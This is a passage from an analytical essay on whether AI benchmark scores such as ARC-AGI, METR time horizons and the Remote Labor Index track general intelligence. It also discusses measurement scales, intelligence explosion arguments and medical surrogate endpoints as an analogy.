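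In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked at whether newer models find the right answer for the right reason. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. When Mitchell (2023) gave such puzzles to GPT-4 in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, it still did much worse than people. By 2025, o3 solved 77 percent of the ConceptARC puzzles, compared with 73 percent for people.

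Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence and gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to pick out the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer with a rule about which colours appeared least often.

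About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. For people the figure was about 7 percent, but the researchers could not classify another 19 percent of the rules people gave. When it could run software, o3 solved 75.6 percent of the puzzles, so it solved at most 55 percent using the intended rule. People solved between 54 and 68 percent that way, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones. Counting only these answers removes o3's lead in accuracy and may put it well behind people.

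A score can also understate a model's ability. People saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models usually received them as rows of digits. When o3 was given pictures instead, it solved only 29 percent of the puzzles, even with software to help it. It gave the intended rule for 40 percent, so it often found the rule but failed to produce the correct answer.

In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "@". The digits only label colours, so the puzzles stayed the same. On two sets of harder puzzles, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79 to 65 percent (ARC-AGI-1) and from 23 to 15 percent (ARC-AGI-2). Beger and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the model to the usual format. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind these tests, had seen another sign of this: a model referred to the colours that the digits stand for, although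 nobody had told it what they were. Symbols may also be harder for the model to read, which could explain some of the fall. GPT-5.2 still kept most of its score on both sets.

Newer models still solve such puzzles inconsistently. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 ideas, each with ten grids to solve. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but no model got all ten grids right on more than 24 percent of the puzzles. Models may have found rules that worked only for some grids. Frequent errors in applying the right rule could also explain the figures. A model that found the right rule for 70 percent of the puzzles, but got one in ten of their grids wrong, would score 63 percent on grids and 24 percent on whole puzzles.

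The same study found evidence of real abstraction. Inside the models, puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when their rules were very different. Memorising a separate trick for each puzzle would not produce this pattern. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, so their results don't cover the strongest ones.

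### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet published the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued there that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can get as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a system that reaches a given level of skill:

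intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is difficult when a task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is much more intelligent by this definition.

These quantities are hard to measure, so ARC approximates them. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. But the score is only the share of puzzles solved. Training a model on a million similar puzzles will raise its score, but it will also increase the model's experience, which is in the denominator of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The model could therefore score higher than its predecessor and be less intelligent by that definition.

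### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

Most AI systems scored below 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). At the end of 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent when it used more computing power. People had averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier set of the puzzles. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

Chollet and his colleagues replaced the test with ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine rules in more complicated ways. When they described it in a paper in May 2025, the best AI score was 3.0 percent. By July 2026, the best score was above 90 percent.

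Much smaller systems also caught up. ARC Prize runs an annual contest in which programs must work without internet access. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figure.

High scores on these puzzles don't require broad abilities. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. Mondorf and colleagues trained a program called VARC only on puzzles from their generator. It got 17.6 percent of their test grids right, while Qwen3-32B, a language model that can also write essays and code, got 10.5 percent. Ranking the two by general intelligence using this score would put them in the wrong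 order.

### The fall on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that even a carefully made set of fixed puzzles can become open to overfitting once training data targets it directly. In March 2026 the designers therefore released a different kind of test, made up of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and discover what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a system that learns slowly can get a low score even if it finishes a level.

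People can solve all of the games, but no AI system scored even 1 percent when the test came out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, also scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives some later results under two test setups. ARC Prize published the September scores, and the December ones come from Faisal's short news report.

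| Date | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Two scores for one model

The setups differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. They preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

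OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve longstanding open problems in mathematics but played these games so badly. Letting the model keep its reasoning and condense its history tripled its score.

Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's features and no extended reasoning, but 62.7 percent in the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting. The model was the same both times, so neither its training nor its size can explain the gap. A person who forgot everything after each move and had only a page of notes to go on would probably do worse too.

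The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same help, while the other score is a better guide to what people can do with the product. Mixing the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the figures came from different setups. On the standard harness alone, the score still rose eightfold.

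ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. It had tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people by the test's own measure. It used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

This measure counts only the experience a player gets within a game. Chollet's definition counts all relevant experience, including any practice on similar games during training, and outsiders don't know how much of that practice Astra had. The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this type, but much weaker evidence that it learns efficiently in Chollet's sense.

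ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra met this definition, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

### Freelance projects

Paid work requires a wider range of skills than games do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that companies and individuals had hired freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional produced, and the score is the share of projects on which the system's work is at least as good.

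Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score on the index rose from 2.5 percent when it appeared in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the higher score, about twice that of the next best model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best system could therefore do about one freelance project in six in the month when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was above 90 percent.

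The two percentages are hard to compare directly, because one serious mistake can spoil a long project. If a project had 50 steps that all had to go right, a success rate of 2.5 percent would mean that about 7 percent of steps went wrong, and a rate of 16.1 percent would mean that 3.6 percent did. The error rate per step would have halved, a bigger improvement than the low score suggests. But if the same reasoning applied to ARC-AGI-2, going from 3 to 90 percent would mean cutting the error rate about thirtyfold. The ARC figures cover 14 months and the freelance figures nine, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap between the two improvements.

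One explanation is that the projects depend on abilities that improved less than reasoning did. To produce an architect's drawing or an animated video, a system must see what it has made and notice the mistakes. When Beger and colleagues gave models pictures instead of digits, accuracy fell sharply even though the models often identified the rule. If poor vision holds a system back, better reasoning will not make it a good animator, and the second step of the link assumption will fail for that kind of work.

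In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index and two similar tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a system could do very well on them without being able to do a whole job. A freelancer, for example, also has to find out what a client really wants and keep track of a project over months.

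### Other tests of professional work

Later models have improved at other kinds of work too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the best model on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, was Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 53.9 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4 percent, though it could play nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game at least as efficiently as a typical person.

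Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, which involves controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6 percent. Anthropic says the new model improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for. If so, this is a good example of far transfer, though only the company knows what the training included.

OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence refers to economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on an internal successor to GDPval.

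The strongest models don't always rank in the same order on reasoning games as they do on professional work. Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claimed that its model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on a test of long professional assignments and had more than twice Fable's pass rate on legal work. These are a competitor's figures, and the comparison on long assignments left out nine of Fable's 122 tasks. They still suggest that when two models are close, reasoning scores are a poor way to predict which will be better at legal work.

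### New tests and fast recoveries

Sceptics can argue that each new test shows the last score reflected only a narrow skill. A person who is good at ARC's grid puzzles can also learn simple games made from similar grids. By March 2026, AI systems had become much better at the puzzles but could make almost no progress in the games. The first version of the puzzle test had already misled people in this way, since a score of 88 percent on it was followed by 3 percent on the second version.

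These falls are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designers aim for them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version of the test was designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Suppose a system could do 95 out of 100 kinds of task as well as a person. Designers looking for a hard test would choose from the other five, and the system would score close to zero. A low first score shows that the system has a weakness, but not how much of its general ability is missing. By OpenAI's account, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was solving research problems in mathematics while it scored 7.8 percent on the games.

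Those who believe that a general ability is rising can point to how quickly scores recover after each new version of a test. AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3 percent to above 90 percent in 14 months. On ARC-AGI-3, it rose from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in less than six months, even without the developer's memory features. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that models now also reach top scores within months on other tests that were meant to last for years.

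Scores would also recover quickly if developers worked hard on each famous test. ARC attracts a lot of this work, and 8,466 teams entered the two contests in 2026 alone. Once companies knew the format, they could make thousands of practice games and raise scores without any gain elsewhere. The experiment with symbols suggests that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, though it accounted for less than half of the score.

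Tests not chosen for their difficulty are better evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what workers do and collected over 60,000 judgements from experienced workers. They found that AI systems mostly improved gradually and on many tasks at once. There was little sign of the jumps on small groups of tasks that we would expect if the systems had gained one narrow skill after another. The study included only tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the result doesn't extend to animation or physical work.

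AI systems have therefore probably become better at many kinds of office work as their scores on reasoning tests have risen. Their results on the freelance projects suggest that they have improved much less at office work than on the tests. The improvement may be broad partly because companies train their models on many kinds of work.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Low scores at its release would be weak evidence against a general rise in ability, because the designers will have looked for tasks that current systems cannot do. A high score from a model finished before the test appeared would be much stronger evidence for a general rise.

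## Can the growth rate of intelligence be read from the growth rate of a score?

Even if the AI system with the higher score is always the more intelligent one, scores don't show how fast intelligence grows. If a score doubles every year, intelligence might also double, or rise by a tenth, or increase a hundredfold. Collecting more scores would not settle the matter, because "twice as intelligent" has no meaning without a scale that defines it.

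### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The finishing positions in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which gives a different ratio.

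A ratio scale has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity being measured. Length and time are measured on ratio scales, so ten minutes is twice as long as five in any unit.

IQ has no true zero, and its average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Other values would work as well. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, two people with IQs of 100 and 200 would score 500 and 1,167. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they would score 0 and 6.67. The higher score is twice the lower on the usual scale, about 2.3 times the lower on the second, and no multiple of it on the third, although neither person has changed. An IQ of 200 therefore does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 100.

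Equal differences in IQ may not reflect equal differences in intelligence. Test publishers usually rank people by raw score and then assign IQs so that the results follow a normal distribution. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because publishers spaced the scores that way, not because anyone has measured equal differences in intelligence.

### Five systems and three growth curves

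If a scale only ranks systems, we can replace its numbers with any others that keep the same ranking. Suppose a company releases one system a year and gives each one the same very long test. The table shows three ways to report the results.

| Year | Problems solved | Problems per mistake | Times the error rate has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8 | 3 |
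| 4 | 93.75% | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 32 | 5 |

All three columns contain the same information and rank the systems identically. Progress flattens out in the first column, is exponential in the second, and follows a straight line in the third. Extending any of the three trends to the tenth year gives the same prediction, since solving 99.9 percent of the problems means making about one mistake in 1,024.

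The best column depends on the use. An airline choosing an autopilot cares about landings per crash. A mathematician who can check every proof cares more about how many problems the system solves, and would hardly notice the change from 93.75 to 96.9 percent. Neither use shows which column is proportional to intelligence.

### Chalmers's concession

Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. His argument requires each generation to improve by at least the same ratio as the one before. The number of problems per mistake meets this requirement because it doubles every year, but the number of halvings rises by 100 percent in the second year and only 50 percent in the third.

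He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. For example, if superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a system at that level must be one that people would recognise as superintelligent.

This restriction rules out absurd scales, but intuition is not precise enough to select one scale. People can rank minds and sometimes compare the gaps between them. Most would agree that a human is further above a mouse than one human is above another. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse, which requires only comparing gaps. But his proportionality thesis requires ratios, and hardly anyone has an intuition about whether a person is fifty times or five million times as intelligent as a mouse.

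### A straight line and an exponential curve

Two well-known graphs of AI progress show the same problem in real data. They include largely the same models, but the best models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a steeper slope since 2024, while their time horizons, as calculated by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, have risen exponentially.

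Epoch AI starts from models' scores on dozens of benchmarks and assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. If α is 1, a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 88 percent is two units above it. The zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI first put GPT-5's capability at 2.7 and later at 150, because it had changed the units.

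METR gives models tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes skilled people. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a similar curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−α(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Log *h* has the same role in this equation as capability has in Epoch AI's.

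The two graphs are therefore nearly the same graph with different vertical axes. METR's exponential curve becomes a roughly straight line if the graph shows the logarithm of the horizon. A graph of the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes is also roughly a straight line. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points, so a model that completes 74 percent of the tasks has about 16 times the horizon of one that completes 50 percent.

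### Which graph is closer to intelligence

Treating the horizon as proportional to intelligence leads to the strange conclusion that one update added more intelligence than the entire previous history of AI. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426. The result is less extreme when the horizon is measured by tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. On that measure, the update added about 40 percent as much as everything before it.

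The curve may be exponential partly because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student might solve a mathematics problem in an hour, while someone who stopped studying mathematics after school would need months of study first. The times differ by a factor of hundreds, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more intelligent. Skilled people can also take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks taken from METR's own code.

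The time horizon is still a ratio scale for task length, since minutes have a true zero. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so the claim that models can complete tasks twice as long as before is clear and useful, at least for tasks like METR's. It is doubtful whether this means AI has become twice as intelligent.

Epoch AI's straight line is no better evidence of steady growth in intelligence. The spacing between models depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves could fit the scores about as well. The overall trend would probably remain under a different curve, because the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, and a graph of ranks alone would look much the same. But ranks rise faster whenever companies release many small upgrades instead of one large one, even if the technology improves at the same pace.

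Changes in the tests can also affect how fast scores rise. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 80 to 90 percent. Its score on one-step tasks rises by 10 points, but its score on ten-step tasks where every step must be right rises by 24 points, from 11 to 35 percent. If a later test contains more long tasks, the same improvement produces a larger gain in the score.

This matters for the acceleration that both graphs show in 2024, because in both cases models had moved on to harder tests at about that time. The agreement between the two measures may therefore confirm less than it seems to. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's graph bends at about the point where models had mastered its shortest tasks and were starting on a different set of longer ones. Epoch AI's equation allows benchmarks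 to differ in sharpness, but it assumes that they all follow the same basic curve.

The acceleration may be real, since developers introduced models that reason at length in the same year. Epoch AI also found it in some smaller sets of tests, but not all. The two graphs are not enough to tell whether it is real, because the same change in testing could have affected both.

### Thorstad's argument from performance

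Thorstad uses performance figures to argue against an intelligence explosion. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, so exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

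Chess is the clearest case. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of their games.

A 100-point lead in rating means a win rate of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so 400 points multiply them by ten. Suppose a program gains 400 points every decade. Its odds of beating its original version are 10 to 1 after ten years, 100 to 1 after twenty and 1,000 to 1 after thirty. Its rating has risen linearly, while its odds have grown exponentially. The odds also have a true zero, for a player who always loses.

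Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that consistently show exponential growth, and says they have not offered any plausible ones. Odds of winning and METR's time horizon both grow exponentially, but neither is the evidence a defender of the intelligence explosion needs. For example, a program that never loses to people has infinite odds of beating them, but it is not infinitely more intelligent than they are. The chess figures do not show that intelligence grew either linearly or exponentially.

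The same problem affects an equation in the Princeton post. The post argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence *I* will grow at a rate proportional to log *I*. Intelligence at time *T* will then be roughly *T* log *T*, which grows barely faster than a straight line. If we instead measure intelligence by *J* = e^*I*, which ranks the machines in the same order, intelligence at time *T* will be roughly *T* to the power *T*, which grows faster than any exponential. At time 10, *I* is 23 and *J* is ten billion. The machines and their arrival dates are the same on both scales, so whether this counts as an explosion depends on the choice between *I* and *J*.

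Part of Thorstad's argument still holds. If every extra 100 Elo points requires several times as much computing power as the previous 100, progress will slow once computing power stops growing exponentially. This is true whichever scale is used to measure progress, because it concerns how long the next improvement takes, not how large it is. Princeton CITP is also right that anyone who argues for an intelligence explosion has to show that machine design won't have similarly diminishing returns.

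Thorstad also has a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who accepts this figure has to explain why such a large increase brought so little of the power people expect from a superintelligence.

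### Speed and intelligence

Speed is an appealing substitute for test scores because it has a ratio scale. A computer that takes half as long over the same calculation is exactly twice as fast. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats AI researcher Toby Walsh's objection that speed alone doesn't make something intelligent, since a dog would never beat a decent chess player however fast it thought.

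In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) considers how speed affects a simulated mind's decisions. If the mind and its whole simulated world run twice as fast, the mind makes the same decisions and notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think between events and should decide better. This improvement may have a limit, since more thinking about the same few observations eventually stops helping.

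Adding more minds has an equally uncertain effect. Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part, although an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant.

Chalmers suggests that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed could have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This is plausible, since a team that did a century of research in a year would change the world even if it were no more intelligent than today's scientists. A forecaster could measure that gain in speed without measuring intelligence.

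### Scales that go beyond human ability

A scale for superintelligence has to work on tasks that no human can do. METR's method can't, because it depends on how long tasks take people. Equations like Epoch AI's, which psychologists call item response models, don't need human times. They can place an AI model above every human if testers have hard enough problems and know the answers. But testers have to link easy tests to harder ones through the AI models that took both, and small errors in the assumed curves can build up with each added test.

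Contests can rate machines without an answer sheet. Chess programs far better than any person can still earn ratings by playing one another. Outside games, a contest usually needs a judge who can recognise the better answer. Letting machines set problems for each other doesn't solve this, because a machine can win by knowing a secret rather than by being more intelligent. For example, it can multiply two huge prime numbers and ask its opponent to find them from their product.

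Hutter describes a more ambitious scale, developed with Shane Legg. It defines intelligence as average performance across all the environments a system might face, with more weight on simpler ones. Every possible system gets a score between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical system that no real computer could run, has the highest score. Taken at face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

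The maximum may come only from the choice of scale. Hutter imagines a world that consists of chess, in which perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and the best program has an intelligence of *t* at time *t*. Nothing dramatic happens as *t* approaches 1. But if intelligence *I* is rescaled to 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs' scores approach infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.998. He acknowledges, however, that a tiny advantage might be decisive among near-perfect competitors, as a split second can decide a race. He doubts that people are already close to the top of the scale, but cannot rule it out.

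### Alexander's infinite numbers

Measuring intelligence with ordinary numbers also means assuming that a series of machines, each at least one point above the last, must eventually pass every level. That follows from how numbers work, not from anything about minds. Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives the counterexample of a master machine that could spend eternity designing machines, each much more intelligent than the last, while keeping all of them less intelligent than itself.

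Alexander therefore measures intelligence with ordinal numbers, which continue past infinity. (They share little with ordinal scales except the name.) The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. A machine that goes up by one each time never reaches ω. Getting there requires treating the whole series as finished, and Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes more intelligence than the last. Alexander defines an ideal machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal above all those that it can recognise from a computer code.

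He then proves that machine A is more intelligent than machine B if A knows B's code and knows that everything B believes is true. Under these conditions, A can work out an ordinal above every ordinal that B recognises. A designer that fully understands and trusts its creation has therefore made something less intelligent than itself. A series of machines that each design the next in this way must eventually end, because ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever.

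The proof is weak evidence about real AI systems. It applies to machines that have unlimited time and know every logical consequence of what they know. It also requires the designer to know that its creation believes only truths, but the developers of today's language models know that their models make mistakes. Alexander allows an exception for two designers who hide parts of the code from each other. His example of the master machine is more useful because it shows that improvement in each generation doesn't imply that the generations will pass every level, unless intelligence behaves like ordinary numbers.

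### Delays between a score and wider competence

Wider competence may also lag behind a score. Suppose a score doubles every six months and competence matches it exactly, but one year late. Competence will also double every six months, but it will always be a quarter of what the current score suggests. If the delay instead starts at zero and lengthens by six months every year, competence will double only once a year. A forecaster who ignores the delay will overestimate the level of competence in both cases, but will overestimate its growth rate only when the delay is lengthening.

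Programming offers some evidence of a delay. As models' time horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies found that using AI made software engineers anywhere from roughly 20 percent slower to roughly 20 percent faster. The more favourable result came with many caveats. Engineers may have needed time to learn how to use the models, and companies to build good tools around them. The horizon may also measure something that matters less to engineers' daily work than it appears to.

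A delay has a larger effect when AI systems design their successors. If a new system takes a year after release to become useful to AI researchers, each round of improvement takes at least a year. If each round doubles the systems' design ability, that ability doubles at most once a year, even if test scores jump on the day of release.

AI systems could shorten some parts of the round, but probably not all of them. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues about how the remaining parts limit progress. Suppose a round takes ten months, nine for research and one for making new chips. Even if AI made the research instantaneous, a round would still take a month, so progress would be at most ten times as fast.

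### Claims that need only an order

Some claims about an explosion depend on how one measures intelligence much more than others do.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Each generation of AI systems is more intelligent than the last | An order |
| Some machine will be more intelligent than every human being | An order |
| A high enough score guarantees any given level of intelligence (loose tracking) | An order |
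| Intelligence rose by more this year than last year | A way to compare gaps |
| Intelligence doubles every year | A ratio scale |
| Intelligence rises at least in proportion to the score (strict tracking) | A ratio scale |
| Ten years of progress will take one year | An order and a calendar |

"Accelerating growth" has two senses, which require different kinds of scale. If intelligence goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, each gain is larger than the last, so growth accelerates in what Thorstad calls the absolute sense. In the relative sense, growth is constant at 100 percent per step. Identifying absolute acceleration only requires a way to compare the sizes of gains, but identifying relative acceleration requires a ratio scale, as does any forecast of how soon intelligence will double, such as Bostrom's.

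A claim that intelligence will reach infinity on a certain date depends less on the choice of scale. If intelligence reaches infinity on one scale, it does so on the same date on every other scale that keeps the same order and has no maximum. On a scale with a maximum, such as Hutter's, it would only approach that maximum.

The last row of the table may be the most useful for forecasters. They can list future advances, such as particular medicines or proofs, and record when each one arrives. If advances that would have taken ten years at the old pace arrive in one, progress is ten times as fast. This method doesn't require measuring intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked a similar question about an intelligence explosion, which was whether AI systems that did nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten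 times as fast within five years. Across this and two related questions, the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but considered it a serious possibility.

Economic models often avoid the scale problem by measuring efficiency rather than intelligence. If an AI system can do research as well as a person, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the work the system does per unit of computing power. Doubling this amount has a clear meaning because it doubles the number of equivalent workers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence, though it may give a lower limit on what intelligence and efficiency could achieve together.

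Even if a good ratio scale showed that intelligence was growing, it would not show that the growth will continue. Population can be counted without these measurement difficulties, and the world's population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted this growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

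## What would count as the link failing, and what would be left of the argument?

A supporter of the link assumption can explain away almost any single bad result by suggesting that the test questions had leaked or that the wider gains have yet to arrive. The assumption is only worth testing if supporters and critics can agree beforehand on what would count against it. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they often judge a treatment by something quicker to measure than survival.

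### Surrogates in medicine

Counting deaths in a drug trial can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and assume that a drug that improves it will also help people live longer. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

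According to *Informed decision‐making*, an article on these methods, the surrogate must predict the outcome and must also capture the whole effect of the treatment:

risk given the surrogate and the treatment = risk given the surrogate alone

If blood pressure met this condition as a surrogate for strokes, two patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of stroke, whichever drug they took.

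For the link assumption, the treatment is how developers raised the score, and the outcome is general intelligence. The assumption requires two systems with the same score to have the same expected general intelligence, however they were trained. The two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base that learned mathematics by different methods are far from meeting this condition. Their mathematics scores differed by 4 points, but their scores on tests that need little reasoning differed by 32.

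*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* points out that Prentice's standard is very high and probably unrealistic. But a looser standard can be dangerous, as doctors learned from the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST, 1991). People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the irregular beats to save lives. The researchers gave 1,498 patients either a placebo or one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. They included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress.

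According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients (8.3 percent) taking a drug meant to prevent heart rhythm disturbances had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5 percent) taking a placebo. Rhythm disturbances killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, and the researchers did not know why.

### How a good correlation can mislead

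Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analyses when this can happen, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs as an example.

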